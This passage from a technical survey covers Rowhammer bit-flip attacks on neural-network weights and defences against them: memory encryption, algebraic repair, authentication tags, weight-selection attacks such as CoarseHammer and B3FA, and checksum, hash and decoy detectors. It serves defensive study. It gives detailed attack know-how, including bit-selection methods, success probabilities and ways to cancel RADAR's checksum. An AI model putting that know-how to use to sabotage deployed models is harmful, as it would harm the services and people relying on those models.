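XTS does prevent a deliberate attacker from making exact changes, because the attacker can choose which block to scramble but not what it becomes. This should defeat attacks that rely on such changes to plant a specific wrong answer. An attacker who only wants to wreck a published model has an easier task, because they know which weights are sensitive and one flip in the right block changes about eight signs instead of one.

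Counter mode does not protect a published model from chosen bit flips, because an attacker can run a bit search on the public weights and flip the same bits in the encrypted copy. If the weights are private, the attacker can still flip the sign of any chosen weight but has to guess which weights matter.

Counter mode still appeals to designers because the processor can save time by computing the stream before the data arrives. NIST's *SP 800-38A* points out this advantage, but also warns that an attacker can make specific changes to the data unless something else protects its integrity. Depending on the mode, encryption can thus enlarge an accidental fault or leave a deliberate one intact.

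### Solving for the damaged weights

A code that corrects one flipped bit per word cannot repair the damage once XTS decryption has scrambled a whole block. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) presents a repair method designed for this case. The method uses the equations that relate a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. Given the inputs and outputs, it can often solve for the weights.

Take a unit with two weights, 5 and −3. While the model is undamaged, the defender records its totals for two test inputs. The inputs 2 and 1 give 7, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 2. Later, a flip under XTS turns the weights into −91 and 44. The first test now gives −138 instead of 7, which reveals the damage. To repair it, the defender solves two equations for the weights a and b:

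2a + b = 7

a + b = 2

Subtracting the second from the first gives a = 5, so b = −3. The calculation doesn't use the damaged values, so it makes no difference how many of their bits changed.

Solving for the weights of a real layer requires at least as many independent equations as there are unknown weights. MILR generates its test inputs from a random seed, so it can store the seed instead of the inputs. For detection, it stores one output for each filter or column of weights. Repair requires fuller records, called checkpoints, which Ponader and colleagues keep on a disk or in other storage that Rowhammer can't reach.

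MILR doesn't store a checkpoint for every layer, to save space. To repair a layer, it runs the nearest earlier checkpoint forwards and the nearest later one backwards through the intact layers until both reach the damaged layer. The resulting values are correct only if every other layer between the two checkpoints is undamaged, so MILR can repair at most one layer between each pair of checkpoints.

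Convolutional layers, which are made of filters, are harder to repair. In the last convolutional layer of Ponader and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 model, each filter has 1,152 weights but is applied at only 64 positions, which gives 64 equations to solve for them. Storing enough extra outputs to solve for all the weights would take too much space. MILR instead uses checksums to locate the damaged weights and solves only for those, so it can repair up to 64 per filter.

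Ponader and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights, one trained on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. They compared MILR with SECDED, the common error-correcting code that fixes one flipped bit per word:

- **Random bit flips.** When each bit had a 1 in 2,000 chance of flipping, the smaller CIFAR-10 model kept 80.2% of its original accuracy with MILR and 16.9% with SECDED. Using both together kept 100%.
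- **Whole weights.** With every bit inverted in about 1 in 2,000 weights, MILR restored the digit classifier to 99.9% of its original accuracy. SECDED can't correct such errors.
- **Whole layers.** After replacing a layer's weights with random numbers, MILR fully restored every fully connected layer but only two of the 16 convolutional ones.

The whole-weight test is less severe than real XTS damage. Inverting every bit turns a weight of 0.05 into about −90, while real scrambling would hit four neighbouring weights and could make them extremely large. This difference shouldn't affect the algebra, but the test underestimates the danger to undefended models. MILR also missed some small errors, though these had little effect on accuracy. It found every damaged layer in 78.6% of tests on the digit classifier and 64.7% of tests on the smaller CIFAR-10 model.

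MILR's main weakness is that it saves little compared with keeping a spare copy of the weights:

| Model | MILR's stored data | Plain copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 6.81 MB | 6.68 MB |
| Smaller CIFAR-10 model | 1.51 MB | 2.79 MB |
| Larger CIFAR-10 model | 8.50 MB | 9.56 MB |

A spare copy can't detect errors, as Ponader and colleagues object, but a short hash of each layer would. Reloading the copy would then restore any number of layers exactly, without the rounding errors from solving large systems of equations. MILR is worth its complexity only where storage is very tight and the model's shape suits it. Later researchers have nevertheless applied algebraic repair to language models.

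### Authentication tags

The standard way to add integrity to encryption is an authentication tag, a short value computed from the data and a secret key. The memory stores the tag with the data, and the processor recomputes it at every read. If the two tags differ, the data or the stored tag has changed. An attacker who flips bits can't compute a matching tag without the key.

NVIDIA's confidential mode protects data entering and leaving the GPU with AES-GCM, which adds an authentication tag to counter mode. Mouha and Dworkin warn that if the tag is missing or too short, an attacker can control the decrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't describe any tags on GPU memory, where the weights stay while the model runs.

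For main memory, Intel's cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit tag to each 64-byte line. A damaged line would pass the check by chance about once in 268 million times. The tag also covers the line's address, so an attacker can't copy a valid line to another address. Intel names Rowhammer among the attacks the mode guards against. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

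If a physical attacker put back an old line with its old tag, the line would still pass the check, and Intel doesn't claim to prevent this. This matters little for weights, because they stay the same until the owner updates the model.

Intel stores the tags in memory set aside for error correction, so they need no extra capacity or bandwidth. This weakens error correction, so some accidental flips that the memory could have repaired may now cause a failed check instead.

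Without spare bits, the tags have to go in ordinary memory. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, 28-bit tags on every 64 bytes would take about 383 MB. Full 128-bit tags would take 1.75 GB, a quarter of the model's size. Reading the full tags would also increase memory traffic by a quarter, which would slow a language model by about a fifth if its speed depends on how fast it can read its weights. Using one 128-bit tag per 4,096 bytes would reduce the overhead to 0.4%, but the processor would have to read all 4,096 bytes before it could trust any of them. Some researchers avoid the extra storage by hiding tags inside the quantised weights.

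A tag can be used to detect wrong data but not to recover the original. When a check fails, Intel's processor returns a fixed pattern in place of the data and marks it as "poisoned", leaving the software to handle the error. If the software can't recover, the program stops. An attacker who can no longer corrupt a model's answers may therefore still be able to shut the model down with one uncorrected flip. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode covers.

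Model weights are easier to recover than most data because they don't change while the model runs. The owner can keep a clean encrypted copy on disk and reload the damaged part when a check fails. The service then pauses briefly instead of stopping, although an attacker who keeps flipping bits can cause repeated pauses.

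## Why hidden parameters may not stop an attacker

Defences that hide a model's parameters assume that an attacker needs the parameters' values or positions and can't get them. Both assumptions can fail. Many models are public or are derived from public ones, private values can leak through the hardware, and some attacks need only the model's architecture.

### Public models and their descendants

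Encryption can't keep an open-weight model's values secret, and an attacker can feasibly run a bit search on a downloaded copy. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing gradients for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 68 GB of memory, which fits on one data-centre GPU. For these models, a defender can hide only the weights' positions in memory.

Many private models are only partly private. A company may download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own data. The final weights are secret, but an attacker can also download the original weights.

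Almalky and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. It uses a public language model with the same architecture as the victim, and any public text:

1. The attacker runs the text through the public model and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the signals passing through it.
2. Within that layer, the attacker scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input signal it acts on.
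3. The attacker tries flipping the top bit of each high-scoring weight, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats the process.

This method takes about half the memory of a gradient search and needs very few flips. In 8-bit models, at most 16 flips raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from roughly 10 to over 100. A single flip in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 39.5% to 23.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The attack selected nearly the same weights with four different sets of public text, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data.

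The claim that the attack works without the victim's weights is less well supported. Almalky and colleagues ran their search and their attack on the same public models, and report no test on a victim whose weights differed. Even in principle, a shared architecture isn't enough, because two models trained from different random starting points will order their units differently, and positions found in one would be of little use in attacking the other. Fine-tuning keeps the order, so the claim is more plausible for models with a common ancestor.

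Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested such descendants. They chose bits in three public language models, then flipped the same bits in vision-language models built from them to answer questions about images. Each of three methods picked 64 bits per model, and the team flipped one bit at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut a model's accuracy by at least half. Ranges cover the three descendants of each language model.

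| Public model | Method of choosing bits | In the public model | In its descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 4 |
| | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 |
| | 2019 gradient search | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 1 |
| | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62–63 |
| | 2019 gradient search | 44 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | *Invisible Hands* | 0 | 0 |
| | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 |
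| | 2019 gradient search | 3 | 5–6 |

The two columns come from different tests, an exam for the language models and image questions for the models trained from them, so small differences between the columns mean little. But bits that were dangerous to flip in Mistral-7B clearly stayed dangerous after further training. The method and model mattered more than whether the attacker had the final weights. *Invisible Hands* found few bits that did serious damage alone, although its method normally flips several together.

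Hiding a fine-tuned model's parameter values therefore offers little protection if the model it came from is public. Hiding where the parameters are stored in memory could still work, because Wang and colleagues simulated bit flips at known positions within the model and left open how an attacker would find those positions in memory.

### Weights that leak through the hardware

If a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes it, the attacker has to extract its parameters. *SoK*, a survey of this field by Potluri and Koushanfar, distinguishes exact extraction from approximate extraction, which aims only for a copy that behaves similarly. More than half of the work surveyed concerns side channels. About 64% concerns hardware that computes one step at a time, whereas most commercial AI chips do many calculations in parallel, so attacks that succeeded in published work may not work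 on them.

Rowhammer itself can be a side channel. Whether a vulnerable cell flips depends on the bits stored directly above and below it, so an attacker can hammer a cell in their own memory and infer another program's adjacent bits from the result. The victim's data doesn't change, so a check for altered weights won't detect the theft.

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used this effect to read bits of the 11 million weights in an 8-bit ResNet-18. On DDR3 memory, they recovered about 92% of the weights' top bits and 68% of the other bits in roughly 10 days. They then trained a substitute model using the stolen top bits and about 8% of the original training images. It reached 88.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.16% for the original and 72.68% for a substitute based on the architecture alone.

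At the same rate, the method would take about 18 years to read a model with 7 billion weights. Concealment would also hinder the attacker. If the memory is encrypted, the attacker recovers encrypted bits, which are useless without the key. If the defender changes the layout every 10 minutes, it changes about 1,500 times in 10 days, and the attacker has to work out which weight each stolen bit came from.

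Power consumption and electromagnetic signals can also reveal weights. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how much power the resulting calculations will use, and compares the prediction with the measured power use. The guess that fits best is probably right. The technique works well on encryption keys, but Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found it much harder to use on whole networks.

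Researchers simulated an unrealistically strong attacker, whose measurements, called traces, contained no noise. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key of the AES cipher. Making a working copy of a neural network, even with slightly wrong weights, took 5,000 traces for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11. For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces weren't enough. Networks are harder to copy partly because signals vary less in deeper layers, which makes wrong guesses harder to rule out, and because floating-point rounding can make different weights produce identical results.

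With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions is still an open problem. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which electromagnetic leakage from a language model on an RTX 4090 graphics card was detectable at a distance. It also points out that an attacker may not need all the weights.

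### How much has to leak

A bit-flip attack can work with a partial copy of the network's weights. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) presents B3FA, which first fills in the missing bits. Most weights are close to zero, so it chooses the bits that bring each weight as close to zero as possible. If the attacker knows only 00?0010? of a weight, B3FA fills the gaps with zeros and gets 00000100, or 4. The true value might be 5, which is close enough. For a negative weight, it fills the gaps with ones.

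B3FA then looks for the filters with the largest weights relative to their size and flips the sign bits of the largest weights in them. It doesn't use gradients or sample data. With 80% of the weights recovered, 20 flips cut the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 from 69.84% to 8.1%. With 60% recovered, 20 flips left accuracy at about 50%, but 100 flips lowered it to about 8%. The larger ResNet-50 lost less accuracy, falling from about 75% to 40% after 100 flips at 60% recovery.

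DeepSteal recovered about 71% of all weight bits in ResNet-18, so an attacker could meet B3FA's requirements on a small model. Recovering 90% takes about twice as long as recovering 70%.

An ordinary gradient search did badly on partial copies. With 90% of ResNet-50 recovered, the search lowered accuracy by at most 2% after 100 bit flips, while B3FA lowered it by 44% after 20. The comparison was uneven, because Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random for the gradient search and used their better method only for B3FA. The gradient search might have done much better with the same guesses, so the result is only weak evidence that a small amount of secrecy defeats it.

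The attacker also has to flip the chosen bits. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory with few flippable cells and gave the B3FA attack 90% of the weight bits. The attack never reduced a model to guessing, because most of the bits it selected were in cells that couldn't flip.

### Reading only the largest early weights

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that needs almost no search to choose which weights to change. The attack flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per filter in an image model. It uses no sample data and never runs the model, but it must read the weights.

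Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight θ changes it by −2θ. In a trained model, the error is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and its curvature, H, determines how fast it rises. The increase is approximately:

½ × H × (−2θ)² = 2Hθ²

If curvature is similar across a layer, corrupting a weight twice as large does four times the damage. Early layers are good targets because every later layer processes their errors.

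Flipping the signs of two weights in ResNet-50 removed 99.8% of its accuracy on ImageNet, and two flips in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its score on a set of 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 out of 48 image classifiers. But flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits often had little effect on these classifiers, so the attacker needs to know which weights are large.

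But that knowledge covers a small part of the model. The first ten layers of ResNet-50 hold less than 1% of its weights, and they are also the easiest to recover by power analysis. Even if a defence leaks only the early layers, an attacker may learn enough to succeed.

The mathematics doesn't apply to 8-bit integers, because flipping the sign bit moves large and small weights by the same 128 steps. The attack needed eight flips to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-50 in tests. A variant that computes gradients from one run of the model on random input needed only one flip. In Wang, Larson and colleagues' experiments on 8-bit language models, none of the 64 bits chosen by the simpler version reduced the accuracy of Llama-2-7B or Gemma-2-2B by even a tenth when flipped alone, but one seriously damaged Mistral-7B.

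The ranking also helps defenders. When Galil and colleagues protected the highest-ranked 1% of ResNet-50's parameters from an ordinary gradient search, the average accuracy loss fell from 93.87% to 1.30%. The same protection worked less well on MobileNet-V2, which still lost 44.3%.

### CoarseHammer and the parameters that stay precise

CoarseHammer, an attack that Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026, doesn't use parameter values. It flips bits, no matter which ones, in small groups of parameters that quantised models keep at high precision. The attacker needs to know only the architecture, including the size and number format of each tensor (a block of parameters stored together).

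An 8-bit layer multiplies weights by input signals and adds up the products. The total can easily exceed the 8-bit range, so the processor keeps it as a 32-bit integer. The layer then adds a bias, a fixed offset for each output channel. The bias is stored as a 32-bit integer with the same step size as the total, so the processor can add it directly. The high precision also avoids a rounding error that would shift every output in the channel. Biases are so few that the extra bits add almost nothing to the model's size.

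Suppose a layer's weights have a step size of 0.005 and its inputs have a step size of 0.02. Their products have a step size of 0.0001, so a bias of 0.3 is stored as 3,000. If the layer converts its outputs back to 8 bits with a step size of 0.02, they can range from −2.56 to 2.54.

If the bias's bits are numbered from 0 on the right, flipping bit *k* changes the bias by 2ᵏ steps, whatever its original value. Flipping bit 16 changes it by 65,536 × 0.0001 = 6.55, which is more than the whole output range of 5.1, so the channel is stuck at its highest or lowest value for every input. Flipping any of bits 17 to 31 changes the bias even more, so half of its bits can disable the channel. Flipping bit 0 changes the bias by only 0.0001, which is harmless. A single flip may therefore do nothing, but an attacker who flips several bits is likely to hit a damaging one.

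Language models have a similar weakness in their normalisation values, which rescale the signals between layers. Many quantised models store these as 32-bit floating-point numbers to keep the calculations stable. Each value affects the same component of the signal for every word, and flipping a bit in its exponent can make it enormous.

A random bit flip in one of ResNet-18's high-precision tensors lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for its 8-bit tensors was zero. Flips in the high-precision tensors noticeably changed 54% of the signals inside the network, compared with 1% for flips in the 8-bit tensors.

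This also explains why random flips had seemed so harmless in quantised models. They almost always land in the 8-bit tensors, which hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, and over 99.96% in their four language models. Flips confined to the remaining bits are more harmful.

Abumandour and colleagues first assumed that every flip they chose would succeed. They drew random bits from the high-precision tensors and flipped them one after another, up to 32 in each classifier and 64 in each language model. The attack reduced each classifier to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs and each language model in at least 81.5%. Among successful runs, the median number of flips was 14 for ResNet-50, the hardest classifier to break, and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest language model. By contrast, 64 flips drawn from all the parameters barely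 changed the median accuracy of five classifiers and reduced the language models to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs.

### Hitting any target bit or several exact ones

The flips are also much easier to cause if the attacker accepts any bit in a tensor. Suppose the attacker has tested *m* pages of physical memory, and each cell in them can flip with probability *p*, independently of the others. The target parameters occupy *C* pages of the model and contain *L* bits in total. The attacker divides the tested pages equally among these *C* pages, so each has *m/C* possible places in memory.

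If one page of the model contains *L*₁ target bits, the chance that a given place can flip none of them is (1 − p)^L₁. The chance that all *m/C* places fail is (1 − p)^(mL₁/C). Multiplying the results for all the pages adds up their target bits, which gives (1 − p)^(mL/C). The chance of landing at least one flip is therefore:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

An attack that needs *r* exact bits, each on a different page, has *m/r* possible places for each. The chance of placing one particular bit is 1 − (1 − p)^(m/r), and all of them have to succeed:

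P(exact) = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

One GiB of memory contains 262,144 pages of 4,096 bytes. A memory module with 0.01 flippable bits per million (*p* = 10⁻⁸) is extremely resistant, since the best of 40 modules in an earlier survey had 0.11 per million.

If each page of the model contains an average of 1,128 target bits, or about 35 biases, the exponent mL/C is 262,144 × 1,128, or roughly 296 million. Multiplying by *p* gives 2.96, so P(any) is about 1 − e^(−2.96), or 94.8%. This matches the lowest figure that Abumandour and colleagues calculated for their six classifiers. If the pages were full of target bits, the attack would be practically certain to succeed.

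| What the attacker needs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Any one of 1,128 target bits per page | 0.948 |
| One exact bit | 0.0026 |
| Two exact bits | 0.0000017 |
| 28 exact bits | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ |

The last row uses the average number of flips that a gradient search needs to ruin a ResNet-20. It overstates the difficulty for an attacker who, as in DeepHammer, chooses from the bits that the available memory can flip instead of fixing a list in advance. The first row overstates CoarseHammer's success, because a single flip may land on a harmless bit.

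A simulation of complete attacks avoids both problems. On the same resistant memory, CoarseHammer reduced a classifier to guessing in up to 84% of runs, depending on the model, while DeepHammer, B3FA and the 2019 gradient search never did. DeepHammer landed more flips than CoarseHammer on the most resistant memory, but its flips did less damage. When the goal was only a 10% relative loss of accuracy, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 combinations of model and memory.

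### CoarseHammer on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacking program had no special privileges and couldn't read the model file. The table shows the median accuracy after an attack that used 16 pages of flippable memory.

| Model | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
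| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN (spoken commands) | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Four language models | 56.5–63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

The classifiers averaged 3 to 12 bit flips in their target tensors, and the language models averaged 64 to 67. Language models are easier to hit because their normalisation values fill whole memory pages.

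Fine-tuning doesn't remove the weakness, since it changes the parameter values but not their number format or the size of the tensors. In a simulation, Abumandour and colleagues trained each classifier for 50 more rounds and flipped up to four bits at the start of each round. The training changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, which would make a bit search done beforehand unreliable. Four of the six classifiers still dropped to chance accuracy in every run. Training repaired some of the damage in the other two, but 92% of runs on ResNet-18 and 44% on ResNet-50 also ended at chance accuracy. Quantising the weights further didn't stop the attack, which succeeded in 96% of runs on 4-bit and 6-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

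An attacker using CoarseHammer can ruin a model but can't choose what the model gets wrong. The high-precision tensors also have to be in memory that the attacker can disturb, and some AI chips keep them in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer doesn't reach. The real attack targeted models running from a computer's main memory, so it doesn't show that the same method works on a GPU.

### What concealment can still do

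Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer would defeat ObfusBFA and HammerDodger because it doesn't need the exact positions that these defences move, but they didn't test it against either one. Their argument is convincing when a defence reorders values within a tensor. After a layer's biases are shuffled, the tensor still contains only biases, and a flip anywhere in it can do damage.

This argument is less convincing for the tensor's position. On the real machine, the attacker had to predict which pages would hold the target tensors, and did so from how a program with the same architecture loads its model. Random padding might make that prediction wrong, and reloading the model from a clean copy in a new layout would limit how many bit flips could build up. Tests are needed to show whether these measures would seriously hinder an attacker.

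Encrypting memory with XTS could make the attack worse, because one uncorrected bit flip would scramble four 32-bit biases. A random 32-bit integer is nearly always large enough to disable a channel, so even a flip that would have changed an unencrypted bias by only one step would do serious damage.

Hiding parameters helps more against targeted attacks, which generally have to change particular weights by particular amounts. Guo and colleagues, whose attack plants false answers, assume that the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients from them. A random bit flip in a bias would not have the same effect, because it also disturbs the model's other answers.

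A targeted attack depends on the positions of the weights even when their values are public. Almalky and colleagues built a targeted version of *Invisible Hands* that makes a model favour answer C in multiple-choice questions. It needed test questions from the task, and two flips raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B from 25.3% to 100%. Both flips had to hit the chosen weights, so a secret layout could stop this attack.

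## Finding altered weights with checksums, hashes and decoys

An owner who can't hide a model's parameters can still detect changes to them by recomputing reference values and comparing the results with those recorded while the model was clean. This can work even if the attacker knows every weight.

After a mismatch, the system has to restore the damaged weights or set them to zero. Some other data needs no clean copy because it can be recomputed. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, protect the intermediate results that language models store and share between requests by discarding a corrupted block and computing it again.

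To save time and protected memory, many designs check only some bits, layers or neurons, which means guessing where an attacker will strike.

### RADAR's two-bit signature

Li and colleagues designed RADAR around their finding that a bit search nearly always picks the sign bit. It divides each layer's weights into groups, for example of 512, and computes a two-bit signature for each group:

1. It interleaves the weights, so that each group contains weights from all over the layer instead of neighbours. In a layer of 128 weights with eight groups, the first group takes weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
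2. It applies a mask. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, decides which weights to negate.
3. It adds up the masked weights to get a sum, M.
4. It keeps two bits of information about M:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

Flipping a sign bit changes a weight by 128, which changes ⌊M/128⌋ by exactly 1 and so always changes S_B. In an unmasked sum, two sign-bit flips in the same direction produce a change of 256, which S_A detects but S_B does not. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so the signature stays the same.

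The table shows this for a group of four weights, without a mask and with a mask that negates only the fourth weight. S_A is the first value in each signature.

| Weights in memory | M, no mask | Signature | M, fourth weight negated | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 5, −3, 2, 7 | 11 | 0, 0 | −3 | 1, 1 |
| One flip: 5, −3, 2, **−121** | −117 | 1, 1 | 125 | 0, 0 |
| Opposite flips: 5, **125**, 2, **−121** | 11 | 0, 0 (missed) | 253 | 0, 1 |
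| Same direction: **−123**, −3, 2, **−121** | −245 | 1, 0 | −3 | 1, 1 (missed) |

The mask lets the checksum catch the pair of opposite flips that the plain sum missed, but makes it miss a pair that the plain sum caught. With a random key, any two sign-bit flips in a group have a 50% chance of cancelling, so an attacker can't rely on pairing an upward flip with a downward one.

The mask can make detection slightly worse against an attacker who isn't trying to evade the check. In Li and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-18, 897 of the 913 sign-bit flips turned a 1 into a 0, so two flips in the same group would usually go in the same direction. A plain sum would catch such pairs, but a masked sum would miss about half of them.

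Interleaving matters more because it makes two flips less likely to share a group. Without it, RADAR detected only about 7 of 10 flips in ResNet-20 with groups of 64. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds ten extra flips meant to cancel the first ten. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it.

That result depends on the attacker not knowing how RADAR forms its groups. A 16-bit key has to repeat within a group of 512, so weights 16 places apart would get the same mask sign. An attacker who could find two such weights could flip a bit in each, in opposite directions, and the changes would cancel whatever the key was. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the interleaving distance secret, but in all their experiments they set it equal to the group size, with a fixed offset of 3, so an attacker could guess it if a defender copied those settings.

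With interleaving, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 chosen flips in ResNet-18. The signatures for groups of 512 weights take up 5.6 KB, so they fit in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't alter. On a simulated processor, the check added 0.58% to inference time without interleaving and 1.83% with it. The paper's figure of under 1% applies only to the version without interleaving, which detects fewer flips. CRC-13, a standard error-detecting code, needed 36.4 KB and added 9.7% to inference time.

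### Repair by zeroing

When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero and continues. This works because most weights are close to zero. In the example with one flip, zeroing the group loses the small weights 5, −3, 2 and 7 but removes an error of 128.

Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing the affected groups restored it to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and 60.69% with groups of 512. The paper's abstract gives a recovery to above 69%, but the detailed results don't support that figure. Smaller groups lose fewer healthy weights but need more storage for signatures, about 22 KB for groups of 128.

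Even with groups of 512, ten zeroed groups contain only 5,120 of the model's 11.7 million weights, or 0.04%. Losing nine points of accuracy seems like a lot for so few weights. Some of the loss is probably because the attacker chose sensitive parts of the network and any flips that RADAR missed were still there.

Zeroing works less well on small models. ResNet-20's accuracy recovered from 18.01% to 81.07% with groups of 8 weights, still nine points below its original 90.15%, and to only 61.32% with groups of 32. Zeroing is therefore best used to keep a model running until the owner can restore the exact weights.

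### Hashing the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check fewer layers but use a hash that responds to every bit. HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which needs a table T containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It goes through a layer's 8-bit weights in a secret order and updates a running value, h, with each weight x:

h ← T[h ⊕ x]

The final value, a single byte, is the layer's reference value. If only one weight has changed, the final value always changes too. The table never gives the same output for two different inputs, so a wrong running value stays wrong through all the unchanged weights that follow. If several weights have changed, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of restoring the correct running value.

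To choose which layers to hash, HASHTAG scores each parameter by multiplying its value by its gradient and squaring the product. It then ranks the layers by the average of their five highest scores. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. Hashing two of ResNet-18's 21 layers was enough to detect every attack, and MobileNetV2, the hardest case, needed five of its 53. Each hashed layer takes 257 bytes of storage, almost all of it for the table. On an embedded GPU, hashing added 0.7 milliseconds to ResNet-18's inference time of 198.5 milliseconds.

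HASHTAG's 100% is the share of attacks it detected, while RADAR's 96% is the share of individual bit flips. HASHTAG reloads the whole model after an alarm, so it needs to catch only one flip per attack. RADAR repairs only the groups of weights it flags, so flips in groups it doesn't flag stay in the model. RADAR also rarely misses a whole attack. In a layer of 512 weights with groups of 32, all ten random sign-bit flips went undetected about once in 100,000 trials.

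An earlier method, described by Liu, Wen and Wang (2020) in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, trains a small classifier to recognise attacks. They encode only the sensitive weights and look for the clustered flips that a bit search tends to produce. They aim to ignore harmless random flips, whereas a hash detects any change. Li and colleagues found that chosen flips were scattered among their groups, but flips can be concentrated in a few layers and still be spread out within each one.

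Javaheripi and Koushanfar compare the two methods, taking the figures for weight encoding from the original paper:

| Model | Method | Attacks detected | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weight encoding | 96% | 12% | 47 KB |
| | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 0.5 KB |
| ResNet-34 | Weight encoding | 100% | 4% | 302 KB |
| | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | Weight encoding | 100% | 6% | 26 KB |
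| | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 1.3 KB |

A hash never raises a false alarm over an unchanged layer, so weight encoding makes sense only if reloading the model after a harmless bit flip takes a great deal of time or other resources.

### Decoy neurons

Defenders can't easily predict which layers to guard because a bit search gives different results with different sample data. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, ran the search on ResNet-20 with three batches of images, and no layer received a flip all three times. Hashing two layers could still have caught all three attacks, but the result shows that an attacker has several ways to attack. Liu and colleagues therefore add a few decoy neurons that a bit search is likely to choose, and guard only those.

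A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal that the weight multiplies. The defender makes a decoy by multiplying a neuron's output by a factor γ and dividing its outgoing weights by γ, which leaves their product unchanged. For example, a neuron with an output of 7 and an outgoing weight of 6 contributes 42 to the next layer. With γ = 3, the output becomes 21 and the weight becomes 2, which still gives 42. But flipping the weight's sign bit now changes the result by 128 × 21 = 2,688 instead of 128 × 7 = 896, so the decoy looks three times as damaging to a bit search.

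The smaller weights must be rounded to whole steps again, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points in six models. The defender stores a checksum for each filter of decoy weights, along with a clean copy of those weights. For ResNet-34, the extra storage is 99 KB, about 0.5% of the model, and checking adds 5.1% to inference time. The checksum is a plain sum, so opposite flips within one filter would cancel, as they do in RADAR without its mask.

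Liu and colleagues tested the decoys against DeepHammer and a version of it that avoids the 2% of weights with the largest gradients. The table gives the average number of flips needed to reduce each model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. "Repaired" is the share of attacks after which accuracy returned to within three points of the original.

| Model | Flips, no decoys | Flips, with decoys | Repaired | Flips, avoiding steep gradients | Repaired |
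|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 5 | 90% | 17 | 76% |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 22 | 92% | 75 | 88% |
| AlexNet | 16 | 13 | 84% | 31 | 80% |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 8 | 86% | 16 | 64% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 | 3 | 78% | 3 | 76% |
| WideResNet-28 | 6 | 3 | 82% | 8 | 74% |

The defence detected every attack, because a single flip in a decoy triggers detection. Repair failed more often because the flips in ordinary weights remained. Decoys also make most of these models easier to break. If the checker fails, five flips can ruin a ResNet-20 with decoys, compared with 16 without them.

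An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them all. Liu and colleagues counter this by turning every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy and weakening the signals of many neurons elsewhere. The attacker then needed 82 to 243 flips to break ResNet-20 without touching a decoy or a weakened neuron, instead of 14. This makes the network harder to break, but the checker wouldn't detect any of those flips.

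### Attackers who choose other bits

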